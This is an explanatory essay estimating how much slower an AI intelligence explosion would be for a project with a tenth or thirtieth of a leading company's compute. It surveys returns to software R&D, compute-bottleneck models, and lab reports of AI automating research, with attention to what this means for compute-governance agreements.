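# Takeoff speed when an intelligence explosion starts from small compute

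## What the question is and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems are improving AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, so it could build a better successor. In the version most forecasters now study, AI takes over the research at an AI company, including the coding, the experiments and the training of the next model. All of that work runs on specialised chips, so its speed depends partly on how many chips the project has.

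Suppose a leading company would need one year to get from AI that has taken over the company's programming to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks. How long would a project with a tenth of the company's hardware need, or one with a thirtieth? The answers would be ten and thirty years if speed were proportional to hardware, and one year for both if hardware made no difference. The best-known estimate, from the July 2026 post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, is that a project with a tenth of the hardware would take about six times as long (80% interval 3.5 to 8).

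The slowdown exponent puts such estimates on one scale. If the exponent is p, cutting compute by a factor of k slows takeoff by a factor of k^p. An exponent of 1 means takeoff speed is proportional to compute, and an exponent of 0 means compute has no effect on it. A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut gives an exponent of about 0.78. At that exponent, the project with a thirtieth of the compute would need about 14 years, though this extrapolates well beyond the tenfold cut the estimate was made for.

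The answer matters for governments that might agree to limit AI development. *AI 2040*, a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, recommends this approach, with American and Chinese action delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Limits on compute can keep a project outside the rules small, but they provide more time only if takeoff from small compute is slow. Suppose a covert project, one hidden from the other parties to the agreement, has a tenth of the hardware in the example above. The other parties have ten years to find it before it reaches superintelligence if the exponent is 1, but only two if it is 0.3. In a list of open research questions that followed the scenario, *Plan A*, the group calls its slowdown modelling "central to effectiveness estimates of any compute governance interventions".

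### Milestones

Takeoff speed is the calendar time between two stated capability milestones. A figure in years means little until one knows which two. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, starts the clock when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and stops it at 100%. The AI Futures Project uses milestones closer to the work of an AI company:

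- Automated coder (AC): the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at practically all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence (ASI), as defined above.

All of these concern what AI can do. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of Davidson's report, uses the separate term "impact takeoff" for how quickly AI changes things like an industry or an army, which depends much more on decisions about deployment. The summary's best guess is that going from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence will take less than a year, unless humanity chooses to go slower. A one-year baseline is cautious by comparison, although it starts from a different milestone.

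### Hardware, software and their product

People in the field call computing power "compute" and count it in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is an amount of AI hardware with the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, from the research institute Epoch AI, converts a chip to H100e by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

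H100e is calculated from chips' rated specifications, and it measures capacity for some uses better than others. Running an AI agent depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which a count of operations ignores. Epoch AI's Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Two projects with equal H100e can therefore run different numbers of AI researchers, depending on how new their chips are.

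Software efficiency is how much capability a project's algorithms, data and training methods get from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute, using methods whose efficiency counts as 1. The model's effective compute is 100. If researchers then find methods three times as efficient, a new run of 100 units has an effective compute of 300, and a run of about 33 units is enough to match the old model. Better software can therefore make up for having fewer chips. Because these quantities grow so fast, forecasters usually count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

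Hardware can improve during an intelligence explosion as well. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. In the software loop, training a new leading model takes about three months. The hardware loops are slower, because manufacturing a stock of redesigned chips takes many months and building new chip factories takes years. A project that cannot obtain more hardware has only the software loop. If that loop is strong enough on its own, it produces a software intelligence explosion, in which software improves while hardware stays fixed.

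Whether the loop is strong enough depends on the returns to software R&D, written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, automated research accelerates, because each doubling of research input more than doubles the efficiency of the software that supplies the next round of research. If r is below 1, progress jumps when AI takes over the research and then slows.

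### What a project needs its compute for

R&D compute is the hardware a project uses to run experiments, run AI researchers and train its best models. It excludes the chips that serve customers, which matters when comparing a company with a project that has no customers.

In an experiment, researchers train models with a new method and compare the results. With a tenth of the chips, they can run a tenth as many experiments of the same size, or the same number at a tenth of the size. Smaller experiments would do little harm if whatever worked on small models also worked on large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats whether this is true as a crux of the debate. If the most important advances show their benefits only in large runs, a project short of chips may not be able to recognise them even when its researchers think of them.

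The number and speed of AI researchers depend on compute, because each running copy of a model occupies hardware. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that a leading company could, by the end of 2027, run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. The forecast assumes a scenario of very rapid progress, but it is useful here as a guide to proportions. With one tenth of the compute, the same 6% share would still run about 100,000 copies at the same speed, which is more than the research staff of any AI company.

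*Training.* An algorithmic discovery improves a model only after the project has used computation to train with it. A training run that takes three months on the full fleet takes two and a half years on a tenth of it. The project can instead train a weaker model with a smaller run, or improve its existing model by fine-tuning and similar methods, which take much less time. Either way, it turns discoveries into capability more slowly than it would with the full fleet.

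Dean expected the leading company of late 2027 to give about 35% of its compute to research experiments, 20% to generating training data and only 5 to 10% to running the AI researchers. The sixfold estimate assumes that a project that loses nine tenths of its compute cuts every use in the same proportion. A real project could shift chips to wherever they were scarcest, which would somewhat reduce the effect of the loss.

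### How big "small" is

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of compute for five leading developers at the end of 2025, ranging from 615,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that roughly 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at that time. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, which leaves about 870,000 H100e for R&D.

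A tenth of that is about 87,000 H100e and a thirtieth is about 29,000. In this discussion, "small" means small compared with the current leaders. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2023 was about 103,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that a company with a million H100e could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. At that rate, 87,000 H100e would support at least two.

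Any ratio between a small project's compute and the frontier's needs a date, because the leaders' compute keeps growing too. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If OpenAI's R&D compute tripled in a year, a rival that stayed at 87,000 H100e would fall from a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute to a thirtieth.

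### Three situations that go by the same name

People describe three quite different situations as an intelligence explosion "from small compute", and an estimate made for one can be badly wrong for another.

A project may be small from the start and never have had a large fleet. Unless it steals or copies someone else's model, it must train its own on a small budget. It would then need a long time to reach the automated coder milestone, and the one-year figure for the leading company does not include that time.

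An agreement, a seizure or an attack may take away most of a large project's compute partway through its research. The project keeps the trained weights of its best model, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, and can use that model for the remaining research. The sixfold estimate describes this situation. It compares a company whose compute and labour stop growing at a milestone with the same company if its compute falls tenfold at that moment and stays there. A rival that kept buying chips would pull further ahead than the factor of six implies. The estimate also assumes that the reduced project never has to start a training run from scratch. According to the post, this favours the small project, since some advances may require a new architecture and therefore a new training run on a tenth of the hardware.

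A project may also need little compute because its algorithms are different. If its software were a hundred times as efficient as the leader's, it would have the same effective compute with a hundredth of the hardware. Such a project owns few chips but is not short of effective compute, and we can't predict its speed from a slowdown exponent estimated for compute cuts within the existing approach.

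Much of the confusion among these situations comes from treating a slower rate of progress as a lower starting level. For example, the company whose model has an effective compute of 100 may train it for another year with the methods that are three times as efficient. With its full fleet, it uses another 100 units of compute, which add 300 to the model's effective compute and bring it to 400. With a tenth of the fleet, it uses 10 units, which add 30 and bring the model to 130. The cut reduces the year's gain tenfold but leaves the original 100 intact.

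Assuming that a company with a tenth of the compute has a tenth of the capability would wrongly put it at 40, below where it began, and make a cut look more effective than it is. The opposite mistake is to assume that a project that is small from the start also starts with the leader's 100. If it has to train from nothing on 10 units a year, it needs more than three years to reach the level at which the reduced company begins, even with the improved methods.

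The two handicaps also cause different kinds of delay. A project that starts at a lower level is delayed by the time it takes to reach the other's starting point, and with equal hardware it would cover the remaining ground just as fast. A slower rate slows all the remaining progress, so the delay in years grows with the distance still to go. A covert project that begins with a stolen copy of a leading model has only the slower rate, whereas one that begins with nothing has both handicaps.

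## How automated research can speed itself up with fixed compute

Automated research can speed itself up on fixed hardware because each software improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster and more capable ones, who then look for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

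In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use a toy model to show how progress can speed up or slow down. One AI researcher uses all of a project's hardware and writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows in this case because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last but only doubles the number of researchers.

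Now suppose the work needed for each doubling grows by only half, from two papers to three and then to four and a half. The doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, but physical limits on software rule that out. Ideas get harder to find in both versions of the model, so diminishing returns alone do not rule out an intelligence explosion. Progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before.

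### The growth law

Most models of the loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, R is the research input at a given moment, and a is a constant. S also includes improvements in capability. Such an improvement counts as one doubling of S if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.

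The exponent λ measures how well research divides among people or AIs working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a central value of 0.6, at which twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, each doubling of software efficiency slows further progress by about 16% unless research input rises.

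The returns to software R&D, r, follow from these two exponents. Suppose research input R grows at a steady rate, as it roughly did while people did all the work. Software efficiency S can then grow steadily only if the extra research exactly offsets the extra difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S. Each doubling of research input therefore brings λ/β doublings of efficiency, so r = λ/β.

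Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R depends on S, because doubling software efficiency doubles the AI labour. If labour is the only research input, we can replace R with S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1, and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

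However, research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. Forethought assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which halves the exponent on AI labour from 0.6 to 0.3. With a β of 0.25, that gives an r of 1.2. The table shows four successive doublings, with and without these losses, starting from one that takes 30 days.

| r | Exponent on AI labour | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
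|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 30 days | 24 | 19 | 15 | 88 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 30 days | 40 | 54 | 73 | 198 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 30 days | 28 | 26 | 24 | 108 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 30 days | 33 | 36 | 39 | 138 |

All four projects double their software's efficiency four times, so it ends up 16 times as efficient as at the start. The exponent on labour determines how quickly the time per doubling shrinks or grows. The two projects with an exponent of 0.3 finish only a month apart.

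Software can still improve a lot when each doubling of its efficiency takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would become about 30 times as efficient in just under a year. They think leading AI systems improve at very roughly this rate today, with the help of growing hardware. A covert project needs to reach a particular level of capability, and may do so before the slowdown matters. Having fewer chips makes every doubling take longer but, in this equation, doesn't change r.

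### Estimating r from past research

Because r is a ratio of two growth rates, researchers can estimate it from periods when people did all the research. Epoch AI did this in 2024 for several kinds of software. Its best data came from image recognition, where the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Comparing this with the growth in the number of researchers gave an r of 1.4, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

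These estimates have several weaknesses as a guide to automated AI research. A headcount doesn't measure changes in the quality of researchers. The image-recognition figure is about the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a project can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. Most importantly, compute was growing throughout the period, so some of the progress that the calculation attributes to researchers may have come from their having more chips for experiments.

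Eth and Davidson use their judgement to adjust for these problems. They think counting capability gains could double r, and counting improvements made after the main training run could double it again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4 under historical conditions. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing, so the threshold of 1 lies well inside it.

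Forethought's later calculation starts from the same 1.4 and sets out each correction:

| Correction | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run add to the gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger fleets on which to find new easy gains | 1.7 |
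| Returns worsen by 2030 as software moves closer to its limits | 1.2 |

Evidence supports some of these corrections. The factor of 2 for capability falls between estimates from small machine-learning experiments (about 1.7) and studies of human productivity (about 2.5). The cut from 3 to 1.7 comes from an OpenAI study that held performance fixed and found that image-recognition efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every nine. Forethought's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% probability that r exceeds 1.

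The case for an r above 1 depends heavily on how much the capability gains are worth. As a check, Forethought also estimates r using only the compute needed to run models and gets between 1 and 2. But this estimate leaves out the last three corrections in the table, which cut the main estimate by 70%. The same cut would lower it to between about 0.3 and 0.6. A better model is plainly worth more to research than a copy of an old one that takes less compute to run, but nobody has measured how much more in a working AI laboratory.

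### How much progress could fit into a year

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden built Forethought's simulation to turn these estimates into a forecast. It starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. The simulation runs many times with different values for four quantities:

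- Initial speed-up: software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast when AI takes over, with a median of 8.
- Returns to software R&D: r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Exponent on AI labour: between 0.15 and 0.6, with a median of 0.3.
- Room for improvement: software can become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before it reaches its limits.

The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour. In Forethought's simple version of the calculation, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only 2.8, because they work in parallel and share a fixed supply of experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast contributes a factor of 5.5, because a faster researcher does not duplicate anyone's work. Together they give a factor of about 15. Five AI researchers surveyed gave estimates that imply a factor of about 10 when asked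 directly and 28 when asked about each source of the gain separately. Forethought chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

The room for improvement is harder to estimate. Forethought assumes that training the first such AI takes about 10^28 arithmetic operations and that a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, it estimates that AI could gain 2 to 6 orders of magnitude in training efficiency by learning as well as people do from the same amount of computation. It adds 4 to 10 more for advantages that brains lack, such as far more training data and carefully chosen data. Forethought describes much of this as guesswork. The largest measured gain it cites is two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language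 model.

As software improves, the simulation steadily lowers r until it reaches zero at the limit. An intelligence explosion that begins with r at 1.2 therefore starts to slow after only a sixth of the possible gains, measured in orders of magnitude. With 11 orders of magnitude available, that is slightly less than two.

Forethought gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. For four months, the chances are about 40% for three years of progress and 10% for ten. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to growing hardware, so software alone would need six years' worth of improvements at recent rates to produce three years of progress.

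These odds depend mostly on the initial speed-up. To fit six years of software progress into one, a project needs an average speed-up of six. If progress neither accelerates nor slows after the initial speed-up, Forethought's range for that speed-up gives a 60% chance of exceeding six. Fitting ten years of AI progress into one requires a speed-up of 20, and the same calculation gives a 17% chance. The full simulation gives 57% for the first case and 18% for the second. Its runs with rising and falling growth rates roughly offset each other, so the odds would be similar if r were exactly 1 throughout.

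The initial speed-up depends on how many AI researchers and experiments a project's chips can support, so these odds, calculated for a leading company, do not apply to a project with much less compute.

Forethought also tried two variations. In the first, the project must train each new model from scratch, but it can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, and the odds barely change. In the second, AI takes over research gradually during five years of growing compute. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one then rises from 17% to 32%, partly because this variation starts with a median r of 1.7 and three more orders of magnitude of possible gains. Forethought calls the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

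### Where the loop stood in 2026

By 2026, researchers could begin to measure the feedback loop while people and AI were working together. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether a 1% gain in software efficiency leads, through more capable AI and more research, to a further gain of more than 1%. If it does, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips.

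Their calculation multiplies three numbers. The first is r, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. The second is how much a 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. This is about 0.065 points. The third is how much each additional ECI point raises research productivity, which must therefore be about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

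The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If research productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9%, and each 1% gain in software raised it by about 0.6%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures, the same calculation gives only 2 to 4% per point.

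The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues implies a shortfall of less than a factor of two using Anthropic's fourfold figure, or a factor of about 3.5 to 7 using the METR survey. The latter range overlaps with Naam's. The estimated shortfall therefore depends heavily on how much one trusts people's estimates of their own productivity.

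A different estimate of algorithmic progress could reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, but they also list an Epoch AI estimate of tenfold for all training methods together. If research inputs still tripled each year, a tenfold gain would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per ECI point, so the 9% figure would be enough. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless algorithmic progress has sped up to match, r would be lower.

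Neither calculation directly contradicts Forethought's. The 9% is an average over a period when people still directed the research and AI helped with parts of it, whereas Forethought's simulation begins only when AI can do all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each ECI point to grow as AI takes on more of the work.

Naam argues, correctly, that diminishing returns would remain under full automation. The equation already includes them through β, and the dispute is over their size. His more specific objection concerns λ. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he cites experiments in which adding agents helped get through many problems faster but gave rapidly shrinking gains on harder ones. He acknowledges that the data are limited.

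A low λ would not necessarily mean a low r. Past data show only the ratio of λ to β, so if human researchers also wasted much of their parallel work, β must have been low too. Naam's evidence would imply a lower r if AI agents turn out to divide research among themselves less well than people do, because estimates based on human researchers would then be too high for automated ones.

Acceleration could also be limited to certain tasks. AI is most useful where a computer can check the answer quickly, as when it rewrites code to run faster on a chip. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use the same amount of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration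 in easily checked work is more likely in the near term than one across all capabilities. A project could then become very good at optimising software without getting much closer to superintelligence as defined here.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

The most detailed figures on automation come from Anthropic. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, according to the company, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts of the task under close direction, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

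Anthropic built this index from internal documents and Slack messages, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. There is no standard method for such measurements, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the company's own warning about using AI to assess AI-generated work. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. If AI made four fifths of a research project instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the project would be only five times as fast.

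Other figures have similar limits. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows that the company found AI coding worth a much larger share of its compute than before, but that share may have started out tiny, and using more compute doesn't necessarily mean making more progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development. In fifteen months, models went from reproducing about 20% of the results in one set of published papers to reproducing nearly all of them, but reproducing a result is much easier than finding a new one.

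METR has since examined Anthropic's internal records. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an overview of the debate, quotes its finding that AI progress at Anthropic accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This is stronger evidence than a survey of staff, and it weakens Naam's argument that progress shows no sign of speeding up. But it depends on Anthropic's private measure of capability and on data that outsiders cannot check. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports, second-hand, that Anthropic has also acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025.

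The pace of progress should jump as AI takes over the research, whether r is 0.7 or 1.5, so even a confirmed doubling would leave r uncertain. Researchers could distinguish between these values only by measuring the pace afterwards, once there is little human work left to automate.

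## Whether more AI researchers can make up for fewer experiments

More efficient software lets a project run more AI researchers on the same chips, but those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If additional researchers cannot replace experiments, a software intelligence explosion could stall no matter how many researchers the project runs.

Tom Davidson describes this objection, and argues against it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to the objection, AI researchers could design better experiments and waste fewer of them, but once they had removed all the waste, the number of chips would limit the speed of progress. Each further gain would also need more experiments than the last, because ideas get harder to find, so progress on fixed hardware would slow.

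### How a ceiling arises

A standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function, makes the objection precise:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour and Y is the pace of software progress, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight α measures how much compute matters at today's mix of compute and labour. If α is 0.5, a 1% increase in either input raises the pace by about 0.5%.

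The exponent ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α). With α at 0.5, every tenfold increase in labour then multiplies the pace by about 3.2, however much labour there already is. When ρ is below 0, progress depends on having enough of both inputs, and each tenfold increase in labour alone multiplies the pace by less than the one before.

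If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit, so the labour term vanishes. With K held at 1, Y then approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With α at 0.5, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2 and about 5.7 times at ρ = −0.4. The table gives the pace at finite values of L.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
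| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

For a tenfold increase in labour, ρ hardly matters unless it is very low. Davidson argues that values between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold is too high, since the pace already differs by a factor of three across this range when labour has grown a thousandfold.

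The ceiling on the pace of research is also proportional to experiment compute, K. With a tenth of that compute and unlimited labour, a project could reach 3.2 times the full-sized company's present pace if ρ = −0.2, but only 0.57 times that pace if ρ = −0.4. In the second case, adding AI researchers could not fully make up for the lost compute.

Researchers at Epoch AI took the value of −0.4 from a study of how American factories substitute between labour and equipment. They argued that a similar value in AI research would soon end a software intelligence explosion. Davidson says estimates across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

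### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory figures with data from AI companies. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per employee.

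The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures this response. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use 2% more compute per employee. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research, and if σ is 0, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

Treating raw compute as the research input gives an estimated σ of 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. If the input is instead the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest training run, the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 observations therefore imply either no ceiling on progress from adding researchers or the strictest ceiling the model allows, depending on which input is used.

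The estimates differ because compute got cheaper while experiments near the frontier got more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. An experiment that uses 1% as much compute as the largest run then costs ten times as much as before. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on compute, it may be buying more because compute is cheaper, or paying more for experiments it cannot do without.

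The weakest part of the data is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. Based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. The assumption matters most for the frontier-experiments estimate, where the number of experiments is research compute divided by training compute and therefore never changes. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

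The assumption also undermines a natural argument for preferring the frontier-experiments version. The argument is that adding training compute to the equation completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not happen if raw compute is the right measure. But the research-compute figures are just training compute divided by three, so adding training compute was bound to absorb most of their variation. The equation then essentially tests whether headcount fell when wages rose relative to compute prices, and 27 observations with rough headcounts are weak evidence for that.

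The wage and price data needed guesswork too. Whitfill and Wu had financial statements for DeepMind until 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Their headcounts include staff who do no research. They also guessed which chips each company used each year.

The contrast holds in most of their checks. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, they estimate σ at 2.30 for raw compute and about zero for frontier experiments. However, a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the raw-compute estimate to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies a ceiling. Here ρ is about −0.12 and, with α at 0.5, the ceiling is roughly 300 times today's pace, which would matter only late in an intelligence explosion. The data do not rule out any of the positions in the debate.

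### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. Those estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it by many orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods also find values of ρ closer to 0, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research within days or weeks. But firms find better ways of working partly by trial and error, and in AI research those trials would use the same scarce chips as other experiments.

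Factory data also cover only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers compared a company whose researchers were all as good as its median employee with one whose researchers were all as good as its best. Their median guess was that the second would make progress six times as fast. Real companies already employ their best researchers, so the gain over today's pace would be less than sixfold, and the survey does not rule out a ceiling of 5.7. But it does suggest that researcher quality matters a great deal, even within the human range. The survey is weak evidence because it had only eight respondents, but unlike the factory data, it is about AI research.

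Better researchers may also help in a way the formula leaves out. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding helps less as experiment compute becomes scarce, but better taste gets more out of every experiment. In the formula, better taste would multiply Y directly instead of adding to L, so it would raise the ceiling. How far the ceiling could rise is unknown, because nobody has measured how much better than the best human an AI could be at choosing experiments.

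Davidson's most important reply is that software progress also reduces the compute required for each experiment. When an algorithm reaches the same capability with half the compute, researchers can run twice as many experiments at that capability. The number of experiments then grows along with labour, rather than staying fixed as the objection assumes. Eth and Davidson note that past algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient.

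A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and that their number does not grow. If a project uses its efficiency gains to train more capable models, each relevant experiment becomes more demanding too. Davidson responds that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments fell because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute.

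This evidence is ambiguous because the number of researchers rose over the same period and may have made up for the lost experiments. The number of experiments within each company may also not have fallen. A reader of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the forum version of Davidson's article, pointed out that a company that spends 100 times as much on each model can also spend 100 times as much on experiments. Davidson thought that companies had expanded their training runs faster than their total compute, but said he was not confident. The dispute then depends on whether small experiments can reveal which algorithms will work at large scale.

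Davidson also argues that the ceilings are too low. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. This judgement is reasonable and draws on conversations with people who do AI research. However, he uses it to choose ρ, so that value of ρ is not independent evidence for a high ceiling.

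Finally, researchers could switch to work that needs fewer experiments, such as improving the tools and instructions for existing models. They would need only one workable route to superintelligence. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives this option as a reason to expect a somewhat faster takeoff than the group's model predicts, because the model omits it. No one has shown that work of this kind can lead all the way to superintelligence.

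Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year, despite the shortage of experiments. The objection still carries weight if the chance is in the lower half of that range.

### Whether today's mix is balanced

The ceilings of 32 and 5.7 depend on α as well as ρ, and setting α to 0.5 assumes that labour and compute limit progress equally today. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised this assumption in the discussion under Davidson's post. He imagined a company with all of today's compute but only one employee, Bob, an average researcher who thinks ten times slower than other people. If Bob applied the same model to his company, with ρ at −0.4 and α at 0.5, he would calculate that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress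 only a few times faster. This is absurd, because actual companies already make progress far faster than Bob could.

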